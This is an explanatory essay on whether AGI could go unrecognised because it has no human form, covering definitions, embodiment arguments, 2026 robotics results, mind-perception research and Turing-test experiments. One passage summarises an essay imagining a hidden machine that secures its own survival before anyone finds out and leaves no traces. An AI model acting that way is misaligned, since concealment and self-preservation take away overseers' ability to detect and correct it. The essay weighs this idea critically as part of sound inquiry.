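# Could artificial general intelligence arrive unnoticed because it has no human form? The argument and how forecasters assess it

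## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers and companies disagree about which tasks count, which people set the standard and how much the system may cost to run, so they also disagree about when AGI will arrive. A popular argument is that AGI could arrive, or may already have arrived, without the public recognising it, because people expect a humanlike robot rather than software.

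That claim appears mostly in blog posts, opinion columns and forum comments. Researchers have made related points on other grounds. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), for instance, argues that people who test machines for intelligence look only among abilities that humans readily understand, because it is easier to search there. But that argument is about which tasks people test, and has little to do with what a machine looks like.

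### The term AGI

For most of the history of AI, working systems were "narrow", meaning that each could do one kind of task. The Taipei Times (2025) gives two examples, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaFold, a Google program that predicts the structure of proteins. The term AGI arose as a contrast to such systems, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing it around 2007. The ambition is older. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes AGI as the cause of a dissenting group who kept going through the 1990s, a low point in the field's cycle of boom and bust. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked then about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

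A system's generality is the range of tasks it can do, which is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word, and that now run chatbots such as ChatGPT) were barely articulate but could attempt almost any subject. As Todd points out, both scales are continuous, so the point at which a system becomes general enough to count as AGI is arbitrary. Most definitions put it at the human level.

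Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean a superhuman system, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. The original contrast with narrow AI required neither superhuman ability nor consciousness, and it did not specify what the system should look like. Definitions differ on whether the range of tasks has to include physical ones. Todd's own illustration of human generality begins with a physical task, catching a ball.

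### The image of the robot

The image of the artificial person as a humanlike robot has a separate history. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in January 1921, in which a factory makes artificial workers who eventually revolt and wipe out humanity. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the word to the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) recounts that Čapek credited his brother Josef with suggesting it. These first robots were made of synthetic flesh and could pass for people. By 1935 the public imagined robots as metal machines, and in a newspaper column that year, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, Čapek objected to the idea of robots with "limbs of metal and innards of wire". The robots in his play had come about "by a chemical path".

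Film spread the image of the robot as a metal machine. *Metropolis* (1927) was one of the first films to deal seriously with robots, according to *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 134 science-fiction films that found 108 distinct robots. Of these, 74 were humanoid (shaped like a human body, with a head, trunk, arms and legs), and 63 of the 74 had metal in their construction. Sixty-eight of the 74 could also deal with people at an almost human level, so audiences mostly saw the human shape and the humanlike mind together. The survey is weaker evidence of what the public expects. Saffari and colleagues chose popular films that already had a robot in them, fewer than 6% of which were made before 1980, and they present the effect on audiences as a prediction that still has to be tested with questionnaires. Their sample also includes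 characters without a body, such as VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot* (2004).

Films give the arrival of AI a date as well as a body. Musser recalls that HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, went into operation on January 12, 1992, and Skynet, the hostile system in the *Terminator* films, became a new order of intelligence on August 29, 1997.

### The claim as people make it

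*When AGI comes*, a short Data Science Central blog post by Ajit Jaokar, is perhaps the plainest statement of the claim. Jaokar blames the media for teaching people to picture AGI as something like the Terminator, and contrasts that picture with two books. He says the AGI in *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, "looks like a search engine". James Lovelock's *Novacene* imagines cyborgs so far superior to humans that they might keep people as pets. Neither book gives its machines a humanoid form, and Jaokar concludes that AGI may look very different from the films. He does not say that AGI has arrived.

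In the 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of the day already had the most important parts of AGI. A commenter in a forum thread on the essay, under the same title, went further. The commenter wrote that people "assume it would look and act like an AI in a movie", and concluded that language models had been AGI all along, unnoticed "because they aren't people". Others in the thread disagreed, but hardly any of their objections were about bodies. One proposed that an AGI should be able to hold down a low-level job from home without someone checking every step, and found that GPT-4 could not.

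Other popular versions of the argument rely less on the missing body than they first appear to. Butterick, in *Domination*, coins the phrase "Skynet fallacy" for the mistake of taking fiction as a guide, when writers design fictional AI to be interesting on screen. Butterick also notes how many books about superintelligent machines have humanoid robots on their covers, and expects AGI to be pervasive by the time anyone notices it. But the main reason Butterick gives for people noticing so late is that the system would depend on people and do no visible harm for a long time. Suwito, in *Call me stupid, by definition AGI is already in your phone*, says that the future of science fiction arrived looking different from the movies, but most of the essay complains that people raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Journalists can also add the claim that nobody noticed when their source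 didn't make it. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough*, a column of September 2026, presented Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as believing that AGI had happened "and nobody noticed". Huang's quoted remark was that "for many tasks" one could say it had been achieved, which is a point about definitions.

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

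1. General intelligence does not need a human body.
2. People recognise general intelligence mainly by human form.
3. So people would fail to recognise a general system that lacked human form.
4. So AGI may be nearer than people think, or already here.

The first step is ambiguous because "a human body" can mean two things. A system may be humanoid, or it may only be embodied, meaning that it acts in the physical world through sensors and moving parts of any shape. In *Humanoid robots won't surprise us when they arrive*, O'Toole describes an embodied machine that nobody would call humanoid, a tall pole on a wheeled base that was taking inventory in a hardware store. No other customer looked up at it. HAL is also embodied, because it runs a spaceship, although it has no legs. A purely software system has no moving parts of its own. Butterick's example of a killer robot that already exists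 is a program that selects targets for a human to shoot at. That program is still software, even though the result is physical.

Someone could accept step 1 and still hold that intelligence needs some kind of body. On that view, the wheeled pole would remain a candidate for general intelligence, but a chatbot would not. Applying the argument to today's language models therefore requires the stronger premise that general intelligence needs no body at all. Some people who reject the conclusion reject this premise. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is AGI Already Here But We Are Not Yet Present?*, for example, one participant lists "embodied understanding of the world" among what GPT-4 lacks.

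The word "mainly" leaves a gap between steps 2 and 3, because people could also recognise a general system by the work it finishes, by its test results or because its makers tell them. Step 3 follows only if these other signs are too weak to make up for the missing body. It also depends on who is supposed to recognise the system, since a filmgoer may expect a robot but a researcher who tests software probably does not.

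### Why the conclusion does not follow

Even if steps 1 to 3 are all true, they show only that people would miss a general system without human form if one existed. They don't show that one exists. The world would look the same to the people in it whether an AGI had gone unrecognised or there was none, so the possibility of missing one is not evidence that it is there.

A little probability shows how much the argument can do. Let p be the probability that someone gives to AGI existing today, before considering whether anybody has recognised it. Let m be the probability that people would miss it if it did exist. If no AGI exists there is nothing to recognise, so (leaving false alarms aside) silence is certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that AGI exists, given that nobody has recognised it:

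p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose that p, the probability that AGI is already here before we consider whether anyone has noticed it, is 10%, a number chosen only for illustration. If people would miss AGI one time in five, the lack of reports is strong evidence against it, and the probability falls to about 2%. If they would miss it nine times in ten, the probability falls only to about 9%. If they would always miss it, the probability stays at 10%. Because the probability never rises, human blindness to unfamiliar minds can answer the objection that somebody would have noticed AGI, but it isn't a reason to believe that AGI is here.

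The same gap exists when AGI is supposed to go unnoticed because it hides. In *Would we know if AGI is already born?*, Jaanus imagines a conscious machine that secures its own survival before anyone finds out and leaves no traces that people would recognise. After listing many possible escape routes, the essay ends with a fair concession: "The absence of traces means, for now, only that there are no traces."

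The other half of step 4, that AGI may be nearer than people think, has a better version. People may judge the distance to AGI by watching robots. O'Toole observes that hundreds of millions of people already hold fluent conversations with software, years before there is a walking body that might host it. Anyone who measured progress by the body would be watching the part that is developing more slowly. This would show that their method is bad, but not when AGI will arrive, and it would not apply to forecasters who already look at software.

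Positive evidence that AGI has arrived has to come from what systems can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue from the competence of language models on tasks outside their training. If that evidence is good enough, it supports the conclusion whether or not the systems have a human form.

### Three dates

The question "When will AGI arrive?" can refer to any of three dates. The existence date is when a system first meets a stated definition of AGI. The announcement date is when its maker or someone else says publicly that it has done so. The recognition date is when a stated group, such as a panel of researchers or a majority of the public, agrees. The recognition delay is the time from the existence date to the recognition date.

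The dates on which AGI exists, is announced and is recognized can be years apart, as an invented case shows. A company finishes a model in 2031 that would pass every test in a published definition of AGI, but it uses the model for accounting software and never runs the tests. In 2033 a new chief executive announces that the company has AGI. Few people believe it, because a rival made the same announcement in 2029 about a model that failed. In 2037 a panel of researchers tests the archived model and agrees that it met the definition. The existence date is 2031, the announcement date is 2033 and the recognition date is 2037. The model's lack of a human form did not contribute to the six-year delay between existence and recognition.

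Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect a longer delay in reality. They predict that people will recognise the models of 2023 as the first true AGI only decades later, much as they now recognise the 1945 machine ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. It may be impossible to match an announcement to the date AGI began to exist. Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said in September 2026 that AGI had come, but AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test.

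### How to read a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2035. One outcome cannot show whether such a forecast was right or wrong, unless the chance given was 0% or 100%. A forecaster's long record can be checked, because about a quarter of the events given a 25% chance should have happened.

Forecasters often give several dates instead of one. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2070. The middle date, 2045, is the median, and the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The other two dates are the lower and upper quartiles, and half of the probability lies between them. The forecaster also sees a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives before 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it arrives after 2070 or never, so it would be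 a mistake to read the median as the year in which they expect it. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI would never arrive would have no upper quartile, because the probability would never reach 75%. The published figure for a group is often the median of its members' medians, which does not show how widely they disagree.

Every forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions specifying what has to happen, by when, and who or what decides the outcome. Criteria track the announcement date if they depend on a company's statement and the recognition date if they depend on a panel's verdict. In the invented case, a question that required a chief executive's announcement could have resolved "yes" in 2029 because of the rival's failed model, while one that required the panel's verdict would have stayed open until 2037.

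## Whether general intelligence needs a body

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of thinking that deliberately hides the body. An interrogator sends typed questions to a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, even if engineers invented a material indistinguishable from the real thing.

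Turing was less sure how a machine would become intelligent. He suggested building something like a child's mind and then teaching it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. He thought this need not matter much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, got an education once she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. But he also took seriously giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. The alternative was to start with something abstract, such as chess. He did not know which approach was right and wanted people to try both.

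### Four claims about bodies

An intelligence might need a body while it develops but not afterward, so it helps to separate four claims.

- The shape thesis: general intelligence needs a human shape.
- The body thesis: it needs sensors and moving parts, but their shape does not matter.
- The history thesis: it needs a past of sensing and acting in the world, even if it later loses its body.
- The no-body thesis: it needs none of these.

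Step 1 of the argument requires only that the shape thesis be false. The argument covers a chatbot only if the body thesis is also false. The history thesis must be false too, unless training on records left by people with bodies counts as a history.

### The case for a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that general intelligence needs a body. He was criticizing the AI of the day, which applied explicit rules to stored facts. He argued that skilled people instead see at once what matters in a situation, because they have bodies with habits and needs. Knowing what a chair is, for example, includes knowing how to sit on one, which depends on how knees bend and on what it is like to be tired. A programmer who tried to write all this down would never finish, because each fact needs further facts to settle when it applies.

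Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an engineer's version of the argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move than it then took to add language and expert reasoning. Brooks inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once perception and movement are in place. His laboratory built robots from layers of simple controllers that linked sensors closely to motors, without a central model of the world. One of them, Herbert, wandered the offices collecting empty drink cans.

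Herbert was not humanoid, and the 1991 argument does not require a human shape. Brooks did later build a humanoid robot, Cog, partly because he thought a machine would need a humanlike body to develop humanlike concepts. This is about as close as a serious researcher has come to the shape thesis, and Dreyfus's chair example supports a similar view. But both arguments are about *humanlike* understanding. A creature without knees might think about chairs differently from us and still be able to learn, plan and solve problems across a wide range of tasks.

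In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad's solution was to connect some basic words to the world through the senses and define the rest in terms of them. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. This supports the history thesis better than the body thesis, since someone who learned the basic words and then went blind would still know what "zebra" meant.

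### Replies, and how far they reach

Language models complicate all three arguments. No programmer listed the facts about chairs for them, so Dreyfus's point about endless rules does not apply directly. Brooks expected reasoning to come after perception and movement, but it came first. He seems to have been right that perception and movement are harder. In Artificial Analysis' simulated test *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got every sum right on an abacus, but no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

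Harnad's dictionary analogy poorly describes models that take in images as well as text. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) replaced the camera images that models used to steer a robot arm with written descriptions of the scene. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so those two were getting information from the images that the descriptions left out. These models have a little grounding if it only requires some contact with how things look, but images are not enough if it also requires having acted on things.

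Turing's example of Helen Keller proves less than he wanted. She lost her sight and hearing as a small child but kept her sense of touch, and she learned the word "water" as water from a pump ran over her hand. Her case shows that a person can be educated without sight or hearing, but leaves open whether that would be possible without any senses at all.

The most prominent recent reply is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by four academics at the University of California San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They argue that current language models already count as AGI, and they regard the demand for a body as a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI. In their view, we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the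 world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this made him no less intelligent. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence."

Several readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous about Chen and colleagues' comment, thought this argument was too hasty. Will Conner replied that people who ask for a body usually want feedback from an environment, and that few if any insist on a human body. Hawking was an embodied human being with technological help, so he is an odd example to group with a brain in a vat. Conner also accused Chen and colleagues of sliding from "intelligence" to "general intelligence", since the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

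Hawking is a good counterexample to the view that an intelligent being must be able to move about and handle things now, but not to the history thesis, because he did both while growing up. The brain in the vat may have had a body once, and most of us would assume that the alien has a past too. Another commenter, Tim Maudlin, would find it more plausible to infer intelligence from an alien's answers than from a computer's, because the alien had presumably evolved somewhat as we did rather than being built by engineers. On this view, a machine's lack of a childhood is a reason to doubt that its answers show intelligence, though an intelligent being doesn't strictly have to have had one.

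Daniel Story's objection is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a hand is one of those tasks, a system that can't do it lacks something their definition includes, and they can hardly dismiss the requirement as human-centred when their definition is too. In the university's account of the comment, Johnson gives their argument that a general intelligence need not have every ability. An octopus can control eight arms independently and people can't, yet nobody thinks people less general as a result. That would be a good answer if the definition didn't use a particular species as the standard. Because it uses humans, a system can be faulted for lacking a human ability even though people aren't faulted for lacking an octopus's. The disagreement is therefore about whether moving a hand well is a cognitive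 task.

### Paralysis, an octopus and a borrowed arm

A person who loses all movement, including eye movement, can no longer act on anything, but it would be odd to say that they had lost their general intelligence too. The case therefore counts against the body thesis if "body" means something that can act. It is compatible with the history thesis, because the person could move for years beforehand.

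People who have never been able to do much physically are a better test. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a woman born blind and with cerebral palsy, who had never used her hands and had learned a great deal from books read to her. Critics of Dreyfus cited her case, and he answered that she still had feelings and a body that other people could move around in the world. That may be true, but in giving this answer he gave up most of his original claim, which was about practical skill.

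An octopus has no bones, and more than half of its neurons are in its arms. It can open jars, so an animal with a body quite unlike ours can clearly have some intelligence. This example tells us little about *general* intelligence, because an octopus cannot do most of what people do. Conner's complaint about the alien also applies here.

*OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams called the results after five iterations "astonishingly good". The model and arm together are embodied, since they have a camera and moving parts, but without the arm the model is a chatbot. The body thesis therefore implies that plugging in or unplugging the arm changes whether the model is a candidate for general intelligence, which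 is hard to believe because the model itself stays the same.

A defender of the body thesis could reply that a borrowed arm is not a body in Brooks's sense, which requires a tight, continuous loop between sensing and acting. This reply has some merit, because Berman and colleagues had to pause their simulator while each model chose its next command. Controlling the legged robots in real time would have taken about 83 commands a second, and the models could manage only one every few seconds. But this makes the thesis partly a claim about speed, and a person who took a week to answer each question by letter would be no less intelligent for being slow.

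### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a task that people often cite as a test for AGI. A machine has to enter an ordinary house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It must find the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press.

This requires physical competence, which machines of many shapes could have. A wheeled base with one arm would do if it could reach the cupboards and hold the mug. Kitchens are built for people, so a humanoid has some advantage there. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) grant humanoids that advantage in homes but find that the form is rarely the best for industrial work.

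Passing the coffee test cannot be necessary for intelligence, because a paralysed person who could explain every step would fail it. It is a good test of a robot, since a rehearsed routine would not work in an unfamiliar kitchen. A chatbot could be tested on the knowledge alone by having it direct a visitor through the kitchen over a phone camera. A system that passed this version and failed Wozniak's would know how to make coffee but be unable to do it.

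### What robots could do in 2026

Some robots run on a dedicated policy, a program trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Others are controlled by a general language model, which usually writes code or sends commands to a lower layer of software that handles the details of movement. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, for example, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) had a model that fits on one workstation write its own programs for a robot arm. The programs ran on top of a service that handled joint positions, safety limits and basic vision.

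Robots controlled by general models improved very quickly during the year. In July, Berman and colleagues reported that models directly steering a simulated arm completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. No model completed a loop of the office corridors with a real four-legged robot, and one sent the robot rushing toward a glass door because the target was reflected in it.

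By September, the results on simple tasks looked quite different. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), general-purpose agents controlled real robots and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can land anywhere in the bowl, while the puzzle piece needs fine control of position and force.

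Artificial Analysis found a similar unevenness in November, when it gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and then ten scored attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and the next best model, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but nearly all failed to load a dishwasher. Across 90 attempts, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. In one of the ten tasks, a fragment of the coffee test, the robot has to pour water from a kettle through a dripper and spill no more than 5% of it.

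General models now also compete with systems built for robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every dedicated system. Even so, the best of them fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees. A language model may not need to control the robot directly, either. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes coding agents that train robot policies, which reach a 99% success rate on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins.

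Dedicated policies do well on tasks they have trained for. *RxBrain* (2026) reports success rates of 97% for setting a table, 95% for folding and storing glasses and 68% for picking up trash, based on 100 real trials of each task. New situations are harder. In the simulated household tasks of *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), the success rate was 80.8% on simple tasks the model had seen but 30.6% on combinations it had not.

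The largest test in unfamiliar homes came from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, which put its Helix 2.5 model into 30 houses to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to iFeng's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's data about human behaviour completed 9%. In April, Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) had reported an 88% failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, but the two figures come from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure five months of progress.

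In a February review, Rivière and Denain identified this transfer to new objects and places as the main bottleneck. Delivery robots were already in use because small navigation errors rarely matter. Warehouse pickers, which were more than 99% reliable, were also in use because a company can arrange a warehouse around its machines. Cooking was still at the earliest stage of research. In December, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) described a video, shown at four times normal speed, of a humanoid making a whole burger in one continuous take and then cleaning up. This was more complete than the fragments of cooking Rivière and Denain found, but a video of one burger can't establish that the robot could learn new recipes from a few demonstrations, which they had also asked for.

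Forecasts depend heavily on the period they extrapolate from. Playground calculates that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best language model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection rests on less than three months of data, and two model releases eight days apart account for most of the improvement in that period.

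The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, treats robotics and AGI as separate subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lists robotics among the topics of the panel's recent survey rounds, but the panel's AGI question covers only non-physical tasks. Faster or slower progress in robotics would therefore not in itself change the date the panel forecasts for AGI.

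### What a definition with physical work requires

Of the three claims that intelligence needs something bodily, the shape thesis has the weakest support. The best arguments for it concern humanlike concepts, and no result in robotics suggests that a general system must have two arms and a head. Total paralysis is a counterexample to the body thesis, unless its defenders weaken the thesis so much that almost any living thing meets its requirement.

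The history thesis has not been refuted. No human case can refute it, because every person with general intelligence has a past of sensing and acting. Only a machine could, and whether a language model does depends on how capable it is and on whether records made by people can substitute for experience of its own. Step 1 is true whether or not the history thesis is.

A definition of AGI can still include physical work. The system would then need moving parts to do that work, whether or not intelligence itself requires a body, but it wouldn't need to be humanoid. For example, Vulcan, the Amazon machine in Rivière and Denain's review that picks and stows warehouse goods, is a fixed arm.

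By such a definition, the robots of December 2026 fall well short of general intelligence, and so would a model that could do every desk job but not load a washing machine. Adding physical tasks to a definition can only delay the arrival date or leave it unchanged. It would also make the arrival harder to miss, because the machines would be doing chores in people's houses.

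## Whether people overlook intelligence that has no human form

Step 2 of the argument is the psychological claim that people recognise general intelligence mainly by human form. Testing it requires separating two abilities that people may attribute to a machine: competence (thinking, planning and getting things done) and experience (feeling pain, pleasure or anything else). AGI is a matter of competence, so if the lack of a human form only made people doubt that a machine could feel, they would have no reason to overlook an AGI.

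### Agency and experience

Psychologists have studied these two attributions since *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot head with eyes and lips. For each pair, participants judged which character was more capable of something, such as feeling fear or remembering things.

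The answers fell into two groups, listed in *Mind Perception in HRI*, a later study that used the same questionnaire with robots. "Experience" covers hunger, fear, pain, joy and seven other capacities. "Agency", the closest thing to competence in this research, covers planning, memory, thought, self-control, communication, morality and the recognition of emotions. People rated Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child. Although Kismet had a face, they thought it felt nothing, rating its experience about the same as the dead woman's.

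*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a 2026 experiment on AI counsellors, offers an explanation for this gap. People build machines to compute and carry out tasks, so they can credit a machine with agency and still think of it as a machine. But they regard feeling as distinctively human.

In the largest recent comparison, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues asked 975 American adults to rate the agency and experience of 14 AI systems and 12 other things on scales from 0 to 100, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and has no body, scored highest of the AIs on agency, with 39 compared with 94 for an adult human and 4 for a rock. AlphaZero, a bodiless program that plays chess and Go, also scored near the top of the AIs. Jennie, a lifelike robot puppy, scored lowest of the AIs on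 agency (22) and highest on experience (17). If people judged competence by how alive a machine looks, Jennie should have scored much higher on agency.

One result in the study looks more favorable to step 2. Participants rated Sophia, a humanoid robot, slightly above ChatGPT on agency, although the study described Sophia as having "simple verbal conversations" and ChatGPT as answering questions on a wide range of topics. But they also rated a self-driving car, a four-legged inspection robot and AgentGPT, which is pure software, above ChatGPT. These systems all act with some independence, while ChatGPT, as described, answers questions when asked.

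Humanoids did come first in an earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues summarise. Its eight systems included a robot vacuum cleaner and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, but no software that could beat experts at anything, so the humanoids may have come first only because the other systems were weak.

Participants in the 2025 study rated every AI low on agency, below even an ant. This could be a sign that people underrate machines in general, but it isn't a ranking of intelligence, because the same participants also rated the ant above a human toddler. The agency score came from two questions, about working towards goals and exercising self-control, and toddlers have little self-control.

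### What a face or a body adds

Experiments that change a machine's appearance but not its behaviour are a more direct test. In *Robots with Display Screens* (2013), 30 people each used a healthcare robot with three different displays. They attributed the most mind to it when its screen showed the most humanlike face. That measure of mind combines agency with experience, so it does not measure competence alone.

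*Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) measured perceived intelligence with about 70 participants. An adviser with a trustworthy-looking face averaged 3.84 and one with an untrustworthy face 3.49, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The type of face accounted for 7% of the variation left over after the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.07). Appearance can therefore affect judgements of intelligence, but both advisers had faces, and the more trustworthy one did not seem more human.

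*How Can I Assist You Today?* (Tarlan and Erdal, 2024) came closer to the comparison that step 2 needs. It tested the same language model, GPT-3, in a humanoid robot and in a virtual human on a screen. Participants found the robot more likeable and slightly more intelligent. However, the study had only ten participants, and because the virtual agent also looked human, it compared a physical human form with a simulated one.

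Reviews of this research suggest that a machine's appearance affects how much experience people see in it more than how much agency they see. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* (2026) cites one study in which humanlike robots were rated higher for experience than mechanical ones, and another in which a robot's behaviour changed how much agency people saw in it. According to *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), people generally ascribe more mind to an AI that looks more human, but in at least one study this began only about halfway along the range from machine to human, once the agent had features such as eyes and a nose. In a doctoral thesis that combines three experiments with a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), Li found that visual and verbal cues can both create an impression of humanness, but of different kinds, with visual cues making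 people see a humanlike physical appearance.

Two larger meta-analyses come from marketing research on whether customers will accept machines. Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Anthropomorphism in Service Provision*, found that perceived intelligence partly explains why people want to use robots they see as humanlike. This fits step 2, since it suggests that more humanlike robots also seem more intelligent.

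Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, tested whether customers must see a machine as humanlike before they see it as competent. They pooled 1,191 effect sizes from studies of customer service by people and by machines, and compared two models. In one, customers see a machine as competent because they see it as humanlike. In the other, the two impressions form side by side. The second model fared better, so customers may find a machine competent without finding it humanlike. Customers saw machines as no less competent than people in tasks that could embarrass the customer.

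The two findings are compatible, because a machine could seem intelligent without a human appearance and still seem more intelligent with one. But competence at a hotel desk is much narrower than general intelligence, and Miederer and colleagues compared machines with people rather than humanoids with bodiless software. A better experiment would run the same capable model in a chat window, a wheeled pole and a humanoid robot, have several hundred people use it for the same tasks, and ask them how wide a range of work it could handle.

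### ELIZA

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that impressed people even though it only exchanged typed text. This suggests that people don't need a human form to see a mind. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by searching each sentence for keywords and applying a rule to turn part of the sentence into a reply. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, ELIZA might ask to hear more about the family, though it had no model of what a mother was.

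Weizenbaum later described how his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He was alarmed at how readily people credited the program with understanding. The tendency to read human traits into simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA's users may not all have believed that it understood them. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* points out that people often treat a computer socially while saying, if asked, that it is not a person. Wanting privacy with a program may be a habit carried over from conversations with people. Still, the users who did think ELIZA understood them made the opposite mistake to the one in step 2, because they overestimated a program that had no body and almost no competence.

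### The Turing test with modern models

Turing designed his imitation game to hide the players' bodies. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it with modern language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first releasing the results in 2025. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes and then chose which one was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through the research website Prolific, played 1,023 games.

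Jones and Bergen gave some models only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also take on the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA as a control. If interrogators had been guessing or not paying attention, ELIZA would also have passed for human about half the time.

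A later replication with 205 participants and 15-minute games used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI to be the human.

| AI | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% | not tested |
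| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

A score of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the AI from a person. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored higher, so interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, they picked the same model less than half the time, so the difference came from its manner and not its abilities.

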